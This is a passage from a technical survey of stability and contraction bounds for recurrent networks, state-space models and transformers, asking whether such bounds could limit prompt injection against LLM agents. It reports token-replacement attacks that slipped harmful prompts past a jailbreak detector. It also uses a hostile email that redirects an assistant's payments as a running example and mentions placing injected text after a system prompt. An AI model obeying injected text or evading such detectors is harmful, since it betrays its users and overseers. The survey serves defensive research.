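The LSTM is incrementally ISS if both eigenvalues of this matrix are below 1 in magnitude. H is the largest value of tanh(c), and α collects the three ways in which a difference in h can reach the cell. With G for the largest value of the tanh term in the cell update,

α = I‖U‖ + ¼‖U_i‖G + ¼‖U_f‖ I G/(1 − F).

The terms account for changes in the candidate, the input gate and the forget gate, respectively. The forget-gate term contains 1/(1 − F) because a change in the forget gate affects everything in the cell, which can hold up to IG/(1 − F). Longer memory therefore raises this bound too.

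These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the resulting gains can be large. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues warned that the analytic bound might be too conservative. For their five-cell model of a chemical reactor, they instead estimated the range of outputs by sampling. By their formula, 2,964 random scenarios are enough to be nearly certain that a new random scenario has at most a 1% chance of leaving the estimated range. Such a guarantee is of little use for bounding the effect of prompt injection, because an attacker does not choose inputs at random.

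None of these studies tested a language model. The GRU study modelled four connected water tanks, and De Carli and colleagues modelled an oven that shrinks plastic film around bottles. Both systems are stable, and Bonassi, Farina and colleagues caution that enforcing stability makes sense only when the system to be learned is stable, and may otherwise produce a poor model. Whether language is stable in this sense depends on how long a model must remember what it has read.

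### How long recovery takes

A proof of incremental ISS shows that a network recovers once its inputs return to normal, but not how long that takes. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) defines the recovery time of an LSTM as the number of steps from when the inputs of two runs agree again until their outputs stay within a chosen tolerance of each other. The paper bounds this time from the weights alone by following β until it falls below the tolerance. For a model that has read a hostile email, the recovery time would be the number of harmless tokens needed before the email's effect on the output stays within the tolerance. If each token multiplies the distance between the runs by 0.9, the distance falls to 1% of its initial value after 44 tokens. If the factor is 0.999, this takes about 4,600 tokens.

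They also relaxed the condition of Terzi and colleagues, which computes the largest gate values as if every entry of h could reach 1. Those gate values actually keep h below a limit smaller than 1. Using that limit gives smaller gate values, and one can repeat the calculation. The relaxed condition applies to networks whose initial state is within the smaller range, such as a zero initial state. On 20 randomly initialised LSTMs, 20 repetitions lowered the critical eigenvalue by 32% on average, and all 20 networks then met the condition. The improvement was much smaller on a trained model of two water tanks.

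To shorten recovery, Yoshihara and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss whenever the critical eigenvalue exceeds 1 − ε. As they raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5, the two-tank model tended to recover faster and predict less accurately. They expect accuracy to fall more in tasks that depend on long-term memory.

### A certificate for a detector of harmful text

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) applies contraction to a safety head, a small classifier that flags harmful prompts before the language model answers. A bound on such a classifier limits how far rewording a prompt can move its score, but does not limit what an agent does with a prompt that passes.

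The classifier in the proof is a linear state-space model:

x(t) = A x(t−1) + B u(t)

s(t) = C x(t) + D u(t)

Here u(t) is the embedding of token t, and the classifier flags the text if the final score s is positive. The attacker may shift every coordinate of every embedding by up to δ. For each entry of the state, Thapliyal tracks an interval that contains every value the attacker can cause. Let r(t) be the largest half-width among these intervals, and write a for ‖A‖ and b for ‖B‖, both again largest row sums. At each token the old half-width grows or shrinks by at most the factor a, and the new shift adds at most δb:

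r(t) ≤ a r(t−1) + δ b

r(t) ≤ δ b (1 + a + a² + … + a^(t−1)) = δ b (1 − a^t)/(1 − a)

If a is below 1, the half-width never exceeds δb/(1 − a), however long the text. The factor b/(1 − a) is the gain L/(1 − c) from the general contraction argument, with L = b and c = a.

To push a below 1, Thapliyal adds λ max(a − 1, 0) to the training loss. The trained classifier's norm a was 0.999 with λ = 0.1 and 1.091 without the penalty. For the 64-token sequences used in the experiments, the sum 1 + a + … + a^63 is about 62 with the penalty and about 2,900 without it. The same shift in the embeddings can therefore produce a bound 47 times as wide in the model trained without the penalty.

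At this length, the improvement comes from avoiding growth. Contraction itself adds little, since a norm of exactly 1 gives a factor of 64 and 1.001 gives 66. The penalty vanishes once the norm falls below 1, so it does not push the norm any lower, and at 0.999 the factor would keep rising towards 1,000 on longer texts. A margin like the ε of Yoshihara and colleagues would address this. The formula also does not explain the sharp transition at norm 1 that Thapliyal reports. At a fixed length, the half-width changes smoothly with A, so a jump between trained models has to come from other differences between them.

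Thapliyal trained the classifier on 10,000 online comments and tested it on 600 others. A comment is certified at radius δ if the classifier labels it correctly and the whole interval of possible scores lies on the correct side of zero. The table gives the share of correctly classified comments that are certified.

| Radius δ | Norm 0.999, all comments | Norm 0.999, toxic only | Norm 1.091, all comments | Norm 1.091, toxic only |
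|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 59.2% | 58.8% | 41.0% | 24.2% |
| 0.0005 | 36.9% | 23.5% | 9.7% | 6.1% |
| 0.001 | 25.7% | 11.8% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 0.002 | 12.7% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |

The toxic-comment columns matter more for security because an attacker wants harmful text to pass as harmless. At radius 0.001, the contracting model certified about one in eight toxic comments.

The effect of length is less clear. In one experiment at radius 0.0001, the unconstrained model's certified share fell to zero by 32 tokens. In another, it was 42% at 64 tokens, matching the table, and then levelled off. If the intervals had kept growing, the certified share would eventually have reached zero, so either they had stopped growing or the comments had no more words to process.

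### The decision margin

A bound on the score guarantees that the decision won't change only if the bound is smaller than the decision margin, the distance between the score and the point where the decision changes. For this classifier the margin is |s|, so an example is certified when |s| exceeds the half-width of the score interval. Correctly classified toxic comments had an average score of only 0.14. At δ = 0.001, the half-width under the contracting model was 0.11 to 0.18 for most examples, about as large as the typical margin.

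Thapliyal concludes that larger margins would help certification more than further work on A. Training has to enlarge the margin relative to the interval, because doubling C and D doubles every score and every half-width without certifying anything new.

The same idea applies to a language model that always picks its most probable token. Suppose the best token has a score of 5.0 and the runner-up 4.6. If an attack can change each score by at most 0.15, the gap shrinks by at most 0.3 and the model still picks the same token. If it can change each score by 0.25, the choice may flip. While every choice stays the same, the model's own output cannot carry the disturbance into later inputs. The argument fails if even one choice in a long answer is a near-tie. A certificate therefore guarantees zero drift up to a stated radius but gives no guarantee beyond it, whereas an ISS bound would still limit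 the drift.

The certified radii are small compared with edits to real text. Thapliyal measured distances between word embeddings and found that 0.0001 is well below the average distance between a word and the same word with a letter missing. A radius of 0.001 reaches the closest synonyms. This comparison slightly understates the certificate, which allows the attacker to shift all 64 tokens at once. Because the classifier is linear, a certificate at 0.0001 for a 64-token comment also covers a shift of 0.0064 in a single token of average influence, which is enough for some synonyms. The certificate does not cover a dozen substitutions or any inserted text.

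Thapliyal also built a larger detector with two state-space layers, which reads token embeddings from Mamba-130M, a small recurrent language model. The proof does not apply to this detector, but attacks on it show that a detector can withstand small shifts in the embeddings and still be fooled by replaced tokens. It caught every harmful prompt in JailbreakBench, a standard test set, and 517 of 520 in another. When an attack shifted the embeddings of 20 harmful prompts within a small radius, their average score fell only from 3.681 to 3.675, far above the threshold of zero. Thapliyal then tested attacks that replace whole tokens. An attacker who could only query the score got 93% of 30 plainly worded harmful prompts past the detector within ten replacements. One who knew the weights got all of them past it. Both attacks failed on prompts wrapped in a role-play template, perhaps because the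 wrapping spreads the signal over many tokens.

A simpler detector, logistic regression on the average embedding of the prompt, separated harmful from harmless prompts at least as well. It also allows a formal certificate, so Thapliyal is mistaken to defend the recurrent design as the only one that does. If every coordinate of every embedding moves by at most δ, so does every coordinate of the average. The regression score then moves by at most δ times the sum of the absolute weights, for a text of any length and without any condition on contraction.

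### Is a norm below 1 necessary?

Thapliyal claims that a norm below 1 is necessary as well as sufficient, and that certification is impossible on long texts when the norm is 1 or more. A small example refutes this. Let A have the rows (0.5, 1) and (0, 0.5), so that its norm is 1.5, and let each token add at most δ to the half-width of the interval for each state entry. The second half-width settles at 2δ, because 0.5 × 2δ + δ = 2δ. The first settles at 6δ, because 0.5 × 6δ + 2δ + δ = 6δ. Both stay bounded because A passes disturbances from the second state entry to the first but not back. In general, the intervals stay bounded when the eigenvalues of |A|, the matrix of absolute values, are below 1 in magnitude, which is possible however large the norm is.

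The intervals can diverge even when the true states do not. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example in which A has the rows (0.6, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.6). Its norm is 1.2, but each step rotates the state by 45 degrees and shrinks it to about 85% of its length. With inputs up to ε, the true state never gets further than 4.7ε from zero. The interval method encloses the state in an upright box, and a rotated box needs a larger upright box around it. The box's half-width after t tokens is 2.5ε(1.2^t − 1), which is about 290,000ε after 64 tokens.

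Xie and Alanwar prove that the intervals stay exact over time only for certain matrices, such as diagonal matrices and matrices without negative entries. Thapliyal describes the intervals as exact for any linear model, but uses a full matrix A with unrestricted signs. The certificates remain valid, since intervals that are too wide can only make certification harder. However, some of the comments that the unconstrained model failed to certify may have been safe, so part of the gap between 59% and 41% may reflect the method rather than the models. Writing a linear classifier's final score as a weighted sum of all the embedding coordinates avoids the problem, because the score's exact half-width is then δ times the sum of the absolute weights.

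Nonlinear networks have the same problem, but the shortcut doesn't work for them. Xie and Alanwar constructed a contractive LSTM, with two hidden units, whose true states stay within a distance proportional to ε. But the interval for its hidden state widens to at least 0.94 for every positive ε. A failed interval check is therefore not evidence that a recurrent network is unstable.

### When each token sets the rate of forgetting

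The classifier in Thapliyal's proof applies the same A at every token. Mamba, the best-known state-space design for language, computes its transition from the token it is reading. Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, write the update of one number in its memory as

h(t) = a(t) h(t−1) + (1 − a(t)) c(t), with a(t) = e^(−λΔ(t)).

The token determines both the target c(t) and the timescale Δ(t), while λ is a fixed positive rate. A large Δ makes the state jump to the new target, and a Δ near zero leaves it almost unchanged. Suppose two runs start with a state of 1 and the target is zero for the next 20 tokens. If the tokens set a to 0.99 in the first run and 0.9 in the second, the first retains 0.82 and the second 0.12. An attacker can therefore choose tokens that change how much of its memory the model keeps, as in hidden-state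 poisoning of Mamba.

Let primes mark the attacked run, and let e be the difference h − h′. Then

e(t) = a(t) e(t−1) + (1 − a(t)) (c(t) − c′(t)) + (a(t) − a′(t)) (h′(t−1) − c′(t)).

With a fixed transition, a equals a′ and the last term disappears, so Thapliyal's recursion does not need it. In Mamba, the term depends on the model's existing hidden state. If the attack can change a(t) by a fixed amount at every token while a(t) is close to 1, these terms accumulate faster than they fade, and a bound that simply adds them grows with the length of the text.

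Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, separate the token's two roles by treating the signal that selects the transition and the signal that drives the state as different inputs. They give conditions for ISS with respect to the driving signal under every possible selection. The result still bounds the size of the state when both signals are the same token, but it does not compare two runs with different selections, which is needed to analyze prompt injection. They also trained forecasting models with a penalty based on a related condition. The penalty removed about 92% of sampled violations but did not by itself make forecasts more accurate when the inputs were disturbed.

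Humphries and Midgley obtained a bound between two runs by measuring the change in Δ as a ratio. If the timescales of the two runs differ by at most a factor e^ρ at every token, then

|a(t) − a′(t)| ≤ (e^ρ − 1)(1 − a(t)).

When the state barely moves, 1 − a(t) is small, and so is the damage from a changed timescale. Suppose also that the targets of the two runs differ by at most η and that those of the attacked run never exceed M in size. Then

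|e(t)| ≤ a(t) |e(t−1)| + (1 − a(t)) E, with E = η + 2M(e^ρ − 1).

The new gap is at most a weighted average of the old gap and E, so two runs that start from the same state, within M of zero, never get further than E apart, however long they run. With M = 1, η = 0 and ρ = 0.1, E is 0.21. Humphries and Midgley constructed runs whose gap comes arbitrarily close to 0.10, so for small changes the bound is within a factor of about 2 of the best possible. The software released with Mamba uses a slightly different update, for which a similar bound holds if Δ has an upper limit.

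This bounds drift but guarantees no rate of contraction, so it doesn't establish the decay of initial differences that incremental ISS also requires. If later tokens keep Δ near zero, a gap opened by an attack hardly closes. On one trained model, the smallest timescale Humphries and Midgley could guarantee was about 10^−21. With λ = 1, the bound on recovery would be on the order of 10^21 tokens.

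The bound is also better suited to small perturbations than to injected sentences. Once ρ exceeds about 0.69, meaning that some timescale changes by more than a factor of 2, E is larger than 2M + η, the limit that follows from the size of the states alone. An injection replaces or adds whole tokens, so it could easily change a timescale by that much.

Humphries and Midgley then extended their analysis from single numbers to whole Mamba blocks, in two small models trained on stock-market orders. The bounds that hold for every input were about 300,000 to 3 million times the largest changes that gradient attacks found. Most of the excess came from assuming the worst case at every stage. When they calculated the bound along a known input and allowed only small perturbations around it, it was at most 12.7 times the largest change the attacks found. A defender who wants to cover arbitrary web pages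 cannot fix the input in advance.

Training can produce networks that are easier to certify. Xie and Alanwar studied classifiers that read a document after a long context in which every token may vary, for example among synonyms. Some of their certificates hold however many times a passage in that context is repeated. They included such a certificate in the training loss for small networks based on minGRU, a simplified GRU whose gates read only the input. These networks kept more than 80% accuracy on unperturbed text in every training run, and the long context lowered their certified accuracy by only a few points. With the same loss, Mamba fell below 78% accuracy in two of three runs. The certificates that cover every possible context made from a set of tokens were informative mainly when the set contained a single token.

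Newer designs are not always easier to analyze. According to *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026), Mamba-2 simplified the transition to one shared decay rate within each group of state entries, but Mamba-3 added a rotation whose angle depends on the token. Humphries and Midgley's theorem does not cover rotating states. Xie and Alanwar showed that replacing boxes with disks handles a fixed sequence of rotations with a loss of at most a factor of π/2, but the loss has no constant bound when the attacker can influence the angle.

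A complete model also stacks many such layers, with other operations between them. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) sketches how to find a local Lipschitz constant for the whole network by checking each operation, but leaves a full stability analysis to future work. Multiplying the constants of successive layers gives a valid bound, but it quickly becomes too loose to be useful. Three layers with a gain of 100 each give a bound of a million. In *LipSSM*, Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues (2026) tighten the bound by designing consecutive state-space layers together, so that each layer's input is measured in the same way as the previous layer's output.

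## Can a transformer be contractive?

A recurrent network summarizes earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory vector, which one could test for contraction. A transformer has no such vector because each of its layers can attend to every earlier token directly.

For a transformer, contraction can mean two things. Contraction in depth means that a difference between two inputs shrinks from the first layer to the last within one pass. Contraction in time means that the difference between two runs shrinks from one token or tool call to the next while both runs read the same new text. ISS concerns contraction in time. In the gain L/(1 − c), the layers of a single pass determine L, while c measures contraction over time.

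A model can forget old input without having contractive layers, and it can have contractive layers without forgetting old input. If the software passes the model only the last 100 tokens, a hostile message loses its direct influence after 100 more tokens, even if the layers magnify differences between inputs a millionfold. If the layers halve every difference but the message stays in the context, the model can respond to it at every later step.

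The two directions are easy to confuse in looped transformers, which apply the same layers to a text many times, because papers often number the repetitions as time steps. Tomihari and Karakida (2025), in *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics*, measured the largest Lyapunov exponent of such loops, which is the average exponential rate at which tiny differences grow. The exponent is negative if differences shrink and positive if they grow, and models that performed well had exponents close to zero. Even in a strongly contracting loop, a hostile email would still affect the result, because these designs feed the input text in again at each repetition. Contraction would erase only the effect of the loop's starting values.

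### A context that only grows

The edit distance between two growing contexts never shrinks. This would matter less if the model's response to the injected passage always faded, but attention, which lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, gives later tokens direct access to the passage.

The model computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. To process a token, the model takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it can read. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values.

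Suppose the hostile message is a single token with value 1, the clean run has a harmless token with value 0 in its place, and all other tokens have value 0. The outputs of the two runs then differ by exactly the weight on that token. If its score exceeds the others by s and there are n other tokens, the weight is

e^s / (e^s + n).

With s = 0 and n = 1,000, the outputs of the two runs differ by only 0.001. Then the user asks which account to pay, and the query for that request matches the message's key so well that s rises to 10 and the weight to 0.96. Both runs have read the same text since the message arrived, yet the difference between their outputs has grown almost a thousandfold. This can happen because the stored value of the message never changed. In a contracting system, the stored difference would have shrunk at every step, and after 1,000 steps almost none of it would be left.

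If the scores have an upper limit, enough harmless text will dilute the message. But its weight then falls roughly as 1/n, which is slower than shrinking by any fixed factor per step, and n may have to be enormous. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) reports the typical sizes of activations and weights in GPT-2 and BERT, two older language models. With those sizes, scores can differ by 200 or more in the worst case. A message that scored 200 higher than all other tokens would keep at least half of the attention until there were about 10^87 of them. Real injections may fall far short of this worst case, but a proof has to cover it.

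Removing the message from what the model can read restores forgetting. Some transformers limit each layer to a window of recent positions. With a window of 1,000 positions and 48 layers, information can still travel up to 48,000 tokens, because each layer can pass it on by another 1,000. Beyond that distance, the message can influence the agent only through what the agent wrote or stored in the meantime. This forgetting depends on the length of the window and occurs whatever the weights are.

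### How sensitive is attention?

While the message remains in the context, its effect depends on how strongly a single pass responds to it. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant L that holds for all possible inputs.

Three tokens are enough to see why. Let their vectors be the single numbers 0, s and −s, let the score of a pair be the product of the two numbers, and let each token's value be the number itself. The first token gives every token a score of zero, so it weights all three equally and outputs their average, which is 0. If it moves slightly away from zero, its output changes at a rate of

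1/3 + 2s²/3.

The rate is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. Since s can be as large as we like, no constant bounds the rate for every input. In general, the rate grows with the variance of the other tokens.

This happens because each attention score is a product of two token vectors. If some token vectors are large, a small change in another token produces a large change in the scores, and the new weights then multiply those same large vectors. The softmax function is not the cause. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the weights never change by more than half as much as the scores, and reports measured ratios as high as 0.4999 on GPT-2.

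Kim and colleagues proposed a variant of attention that computes scores from the distance between query and key and uses the same matrix to produce both. This variant does have a Lipschitz constant for any fixed number of tokens. When they measured inputs and outputs by their largest entries, their bound on the constant grew only with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

Ordinary transformers obtain a constant in another way. They rescale each token's vector before attention, a step called normalisation, which keeps its size below some limit R. For masked attention, the version in text generators, where each token reads only itself and earlier tokens, Castin and colleagues proved that

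Lipschitz constant ≤ √3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n).

Here n is the number of tokens, V is the matrix that produces the values, A combines the query and key matrices, and the bars denote the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If ‖V‖, ‖A‖ and R are all 1, the bound is 25 for 100 tokens and 245 for 10,000, so it grows about tenfold when the context is 100 times as long. Normalisation also has its own constant, which is large for short vectors because normalisation stretches them.

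The square root appears when many tokens attend to the same one. If that token's value changes by 1, the outputs at n positions can each change by about 1, for a combined Euclidean distance of about √n. An effective injection may well be a passage that many later tokens attend to, so this worst case is relevant to security.

Castin and colleagues measured how the sensitivity of single attention layers grows with text length, using extracts of up to 100 tokens. In BERT, it grew roughly as the fourth root of the length. It grew as the square root on artificial activation vectors built to provoke a strong response. If both trends continued from 100 to 10,000 tokens, the sensitivity would rise by a factor of about 3 on ordinary text and 10 on the artificial vectors. The researchers fed the artificial vectors directly into the layers, so the experiment doesn't show whether an attacker could write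 text that produces them. In pretrained GPT-2, the growth could exceed the square root, apparently because the tokens' vectors also became larger in longer texts.

Another bound does not depend on length, but it grows exponentially with R². It would exceed 10^87 for GPT-2 and BERT.

None of these bounds can fall below ‖V‖. If all tokens have the same vector, their average is that vector whatever the attention weights are, so only V can shrink a change common to all of them. Attention can therefore contract in depth only if ‖V‖ is below 1.

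### Multiplying over layers

A transformer layer usually adds each block's output to the block's input, so x becomes x + block(x). The addition preserves information from earlier layers, but it also raises the layer's Lipschitz bound to 1 plus the block's Lipschitz constant. For example, a block that copied its input would have a constant of 1, and the layer would double every difference between inputs.

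These bounds multiply across layers, as they do for stacked recurrent layers. With 48 layers and a factor of 3 for each, the product is 3^48, or about 8 × 10^22. Even with a factor of 1.1 for each, the product is about 97.

The product is exact only if each layer stretches a difference in the direction that the next layer stretches most, which may never happen. The true constant can be far smaller, but finding it exactly is NP-hard even for simple feed-forward networks. *BlockCert* (2025), which extracts simplified blocks from transformers and certifies how closely they match the originals, needs a Lipschitz property to extend its error bounds to a whole model. It assumes that no block magnifies differences, because it cannot prove this for real transformers.

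### What small constants cost

One can also build the limit into training. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, limited how far each weight matrix can stretch a vector and restored the limit after every training step. They replaced x + block(x) with a weighted average,

(N − 1)/N × x + 1/N × block(x),

where N is the number of layers. If the block's constant is 1, so is the layer's. With 48 layers and blocks of constant 3, each layer has a factor of 50/48, and the whole stack has a factor of about 7. They also changed the scaling of the attention scores and removed normalisation.

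The stack factor stays this small only if the blocks have small constants, and Newhouse and colleagues could not reach high accuracy under that restriction. They trained 145-million-parameter models on internet text and measured how often the top next-token prediction was correct.

| Limit on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound for the model | Training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |
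| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| 8 | 10^110 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |

The model that matched the baseline also needed four times as much training text. With a limit of 16, a feed-forward block made of two matrices can stretch a difference by a factor of over 200. The bound for attention grows with the possible size of the activations, which compounds from layer to layer. The models probably operate far below these upper bounds. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the bound of 10^264 was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline.

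A small model with three layers and a bound below 2 did much better on an easier task, reaching 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's works. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) studies which functions such designs can approximate. The only adversarial test by Newhouse and colleagues used image classifiers without attention. The classifier with a bound of 15.2 withstood larger perturbations than one with a bound of 7,619 that was equally accurate on clean images.

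Even with a bound of 10, a small change in the embeddings of a text could change which token the model picks next. Newhouse and colleagues measure differences by their root mean square, which averages over all entries of a vector. If every embedding shifts by 0.01, the bound allows the scores of the possible next tokens to change by 0.1 in this measure. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the whole change could fall on a single token, whose score would then move by about 22.

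A bound of 1 or less would have an interesting consequence over time. Imagine a transformer that writes vectors instead of tokens and appends each one to its context. Let K be its Lipschitz constant, and measure the distance between two contexts by the largest difference at any position. Each new vector then differs between the runs by at most K times the current distance D, so

new distance ≤ max(D, K D).

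If K is at most 1, the distance between the runs never grows. This bounds drift without requiring contraction, although the runs may never converge again. If K is 10, the upper bound on that distance grows tenfold with every vector written.

Even K = 1 would put little limit on an injection's effect, however. Two unrelated vectors of size 1 are typically about 1.4 apart, so replacing one token with an unrelated one can create a difference of 1.4. The bound then allows the model's next vector to differ by 1.4 as well, so that vector could also be unrelated to the original. K would have to be far below 1 to rule this out, and the model would then hardly respond to anything it read. A model that writes tokens also rounds its output at each step, which can enlarge small differences.

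### A transformer controller with a proof

Marino, Modugno and Cognetti (2026) proved incremental ISS for a very small transformer in *Stable Transformer-Actor-Critic Model Predictive Control*. The transformer has one layer and reads the latest 11 observations. It sets the parameters of a conventional controller, which plans the movements of a simulated robot.

Because a transformer has no recurrent state, they define a virtual state z, which the network updates with each new window of observations p:

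y(t) = a₁ z(t) + attention(z(t), p(t))

z(t+1) = a₂ g(y(t)) + f(g(y(t)))

Here g is normalisation, f is a feed-forward network, and a₁ and a₂ are numbers between 0 and 1 that shrink what the network carries over. The queries come from z, and the keys and values come from p. Each new observation pushes the oldest one out of the window, so the input does not accumulate the way an agent's context does.

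For bounded observations, they prove that if a certain number A is below 1, then

|z(t) − z′(t)| ≤ A^t |z(0) − z′(0)| + B/(1 − A) × (largest difference between the windows).

This is the usual contraction bound with c = A and L = B. The number A is a product of three factors:

A = (a₂ + F) × G × (a₁ + M).

F bounds the sensitivity of the feed-forward network, G that of the normalisation, and M that of the attention with respect to z. With the paper's settings, G can be about 6.3 times the largest learned scale in the normalisation step. If that scale is 1, the product of F and M must be less than 0.16, so the network has to damp its old state heavily.

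M also grows with the length of the window. The length-dependent part is 0.69 for 11 observations but would be 6,250 for 100,000 tokens at the same width, so A < 1 would require tiny model weights. This growth is a weakness of the proof. Attention weights always add up to 1, so if no score changes by more than δ, the attention weights change by at most δ in total, however many tokens there are. Using this bound would remove the length from M.

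More basically, the theorem concerns a state z that transformers do not normally carry from one step to the next. If a network computes everything afresh from its last 11 observations, older observations have no direct influence, whether or not the theorem applies. An LLM agent would need either a similar window or a redesigned model that stores its memory in z.

Marino and colleagues also analysed the loop between the transformer and the robot. If ρ is the contraction factor of the robot and its controller when the transformer's output stays fixed, the whole loop contracts, up to a constant error, when

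(1 − ρ)(1 − A) > product of the two coupling strengths.

This is the same kind of condition as the one for an assistant and its surroundings. With ρ = A = 0.8, the product has to stay below 0.04.

In the experiments, four simulated robots had to swap places without colliding, under random sensor noise and disturbances. The robots collided in 5 of 15 trials when training encouraged only the transformer to be stable, and in none when it encouraged the condition for the whole loop.

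The theorems are proved, but training only encourages their conditions through a penalty, and it computes part of the loop condition with a simplified formula. Someone would therefore have to check that a trained controller meets the conditions before relying on the guarantee. The tests did not involve text or an adversary choosing the worst disturbance.

### Penalties on sensitivity and deviation

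*Robustness of Agentic AI Systems via Adversarially-Aligned Jacobian Regularization* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2026) proposes limiting an agent's sensitivity only in the directions an attack pushes, which restricts the agent less than limiting it in every direction. The method is meant for agents that share an environment. During training, a simulated adversary changes the agent's observations step by step, each time in the direction that increases the loss fastest. The method penalises the agent's response to small changes in those directions. This response is Ju, where u is the direction and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input.

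They prove that limiting Ju along the adversary's path allows every policy that a global limit of the same size allows, and more if the adversary's directions leave part of the input space unexplored. They also derive step sizes that keep the simulated adversary's search from oscillating or diverging. That stability applies only to the training procedure, so it does not bound how far a deployed agent drifts. Training also replaces the directional limit with a penalty, which encourages the limit but does not enforce it.

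The freedom that preserves performance also leaves the agent open to other attacks. Suppose an agent has two inputs and two outputs. The first output responds to the first input with a factor of 0.1, and the second output responds to the second input with a factor of 50. If the training loss depends only on the first output, the training adversary pushes only the first input and the penalty stays small. An attacker who wants to change the second output can still exploit the factor of 50. An assistant trained to resist attacks that misdirect payments might remain as vulnerable as before to an email that asks it to forward confidential mail.

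Mumcu and Yilmaz state that their disturbance represents a shock to the shared environment, such as a sudden rise in demand from other agents, and not an adversarial prompt. Their theory therefore does not cover prompt injection. It also relies on small continuous changes, which are not possible in text.

ControlJEPA, a method for fine-tuning language models, uses the ISS-Lyapunov condition itself as a penalty. Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *ControlJEPA*, take the model's hidden states at the start and end of a passage and draw a straight line through them. For each token in between, V(t) is the squared distance of the hidden state from that line, divided by the squared distance between the two endpoints. Training penalises violations of

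V(t+1) ≤ c V(t) + d,

with c below 1 and d a small allowance. V starts at zero, so if the condition holds at every step, V never exceeds d/(1 − c).

This bounds how far the hidden states in a single run deviate from a straight line, not how far they are from those in a clean run. The line depends partly on the final hidden state, which an attack can move. If a hostile email sends the hidden states along a straight path towards the wrong payment, V stays at zero.

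Nguyen and colleagues also let the model violate the condition at some steps, because strict enforcement would limit what it can express. They then prove that the average of V is at most (d + loss)/(1 − c), where the loss is the average penalty. Their penalty is 0.69 even when the condition is only just met, and the loss settles near that value. With c = 0.95, the bound on the average distance from the line is at least 3.7 times the distance between the endpoints, which is very loose. The proofs cover only the passages seen in training, but the hidden states also stayed closer to the line when the fine-tuned models generated new text.

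The method improved accuracy on mathematics problems, database queries and other standard tasks, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues report no tests against prompt injection. Contraction can also be too strong. If all hidden states lay exactly on the line, at most two numbers would determine the model's next-token prediction. Lowering c from 0.95 to 0.8 pushed the deviations towards zero, and accuracy fell from 86.78% to 28.7%.

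## Would a contractive agent forget its own instructions?

Contraction removes the effect of old inputs whatever they contain, including the user's task and the developer's rules. A contractive agent could therefore forget its instructions by the same process that lets it recover from an attack.

Suppose the email assistant's memory keeps 90% of its content at each step. After 50 steps, about 0.5% (0.9^50) of a one-time instruction remains. A one-time injection fades at the same rate, but the instruction is usually older. If the user's request arrives at step 0 and the hostile email at step 40, then at step 50 the memory holds about 0.5% of the request and 35% of the email. Amplifying the memory does not help, because an output layer that multiplied it by 200 would restore the request to full strength but also raise the email to about 70 times its original strength.

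### The cost of a short memory

*Stable Recurrent Models* (2018) gives an early formal version of this objection. It proves that a network that reads only a fixed number of recent inputs can closely approximate a stable recurrent network. So if a stable network does well at a task, the task needs little long-term memory.

Song (2026), in *The Cost of Long Memory*, calculates how much contraction a forecasting model can afford. Let β(j) be the weight that the model's forecast gives to the input from j steps back, and let ρ be the contraction factor. Then

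|β(j)| ≤ M K ρ^(j−1) for j ≥ 2,

where K limits how strongly the state responds to an input and M limits how strongly the forecast responds to the state. Suppose the ideal weights fall off more slowly, in proportion to j^(−α) with α above 1. To keep the forecasting error below a small number τ, the model must then satisfy

−log ρ ≤ C τ^(1/(2α−1)) log(e/τ)

for some constant C. When ρ is close to 1, −log ρ is almost the same as 1 − ρ, the margin that appears in the drift gain L/(1 − c). With α = 1.5, cutting the error to a hundredth shrinks the permitted margin by roughly a factor of ten, apart from the logarithm, and the gain grows accordingly. Better long-range forecasts therefore come with a looser bound on drift.

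Song also trained small contractive models on artificial data. The largest linear model left 0.0007% of the variation unexplained when the target's memory faded as fast as the model's. It left 1.1% unexplained for a power-law target and 4.5% for a target whose memory faded exponentially but more slowly than the model's. These models forecast number sequences. A standing rule is a harder case because its ideal weight never falls. For example, a rule against paying new accounts without approval matters as much at step 1,000 as at step 1.

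State-space language models already give more weight to recent text. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that a token's influence within one layer decays at least exponentially with distance, and they measured this kind of decay in Mamba models of several sizes. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) also found that the tokens at the end of text prompts had the most influence on Mamba's next output.

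Wang, Cai and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit this by placing hostile text after the system prompt, though they tested the idea only on images fed to the models as sequences of 1,024 pixels. Noise in the last 32 pixels cut Mamba's accuracy by 81%, while noise in the first 32 cut it by 2%. A transformer's accuracy fell by 8% with noise in the last 32 pixels and by 23% with noise in the first 32.

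Their remedy is to fix the decay factor of one memory entry at exactly 1, so that the entry never decays. In a test of recalling paired items, this raised the average accuracy of a two-layer Mamba from 72% to 84%. But an entry that never decays is not input-to-state stable, and it would preserve a hostile email along with the user's rule.

### Supplying the instructions again

A contracting agent can keep its instructions if it receives them again at every step. Write r for the trusted instruction and w(t) for injected text, and let

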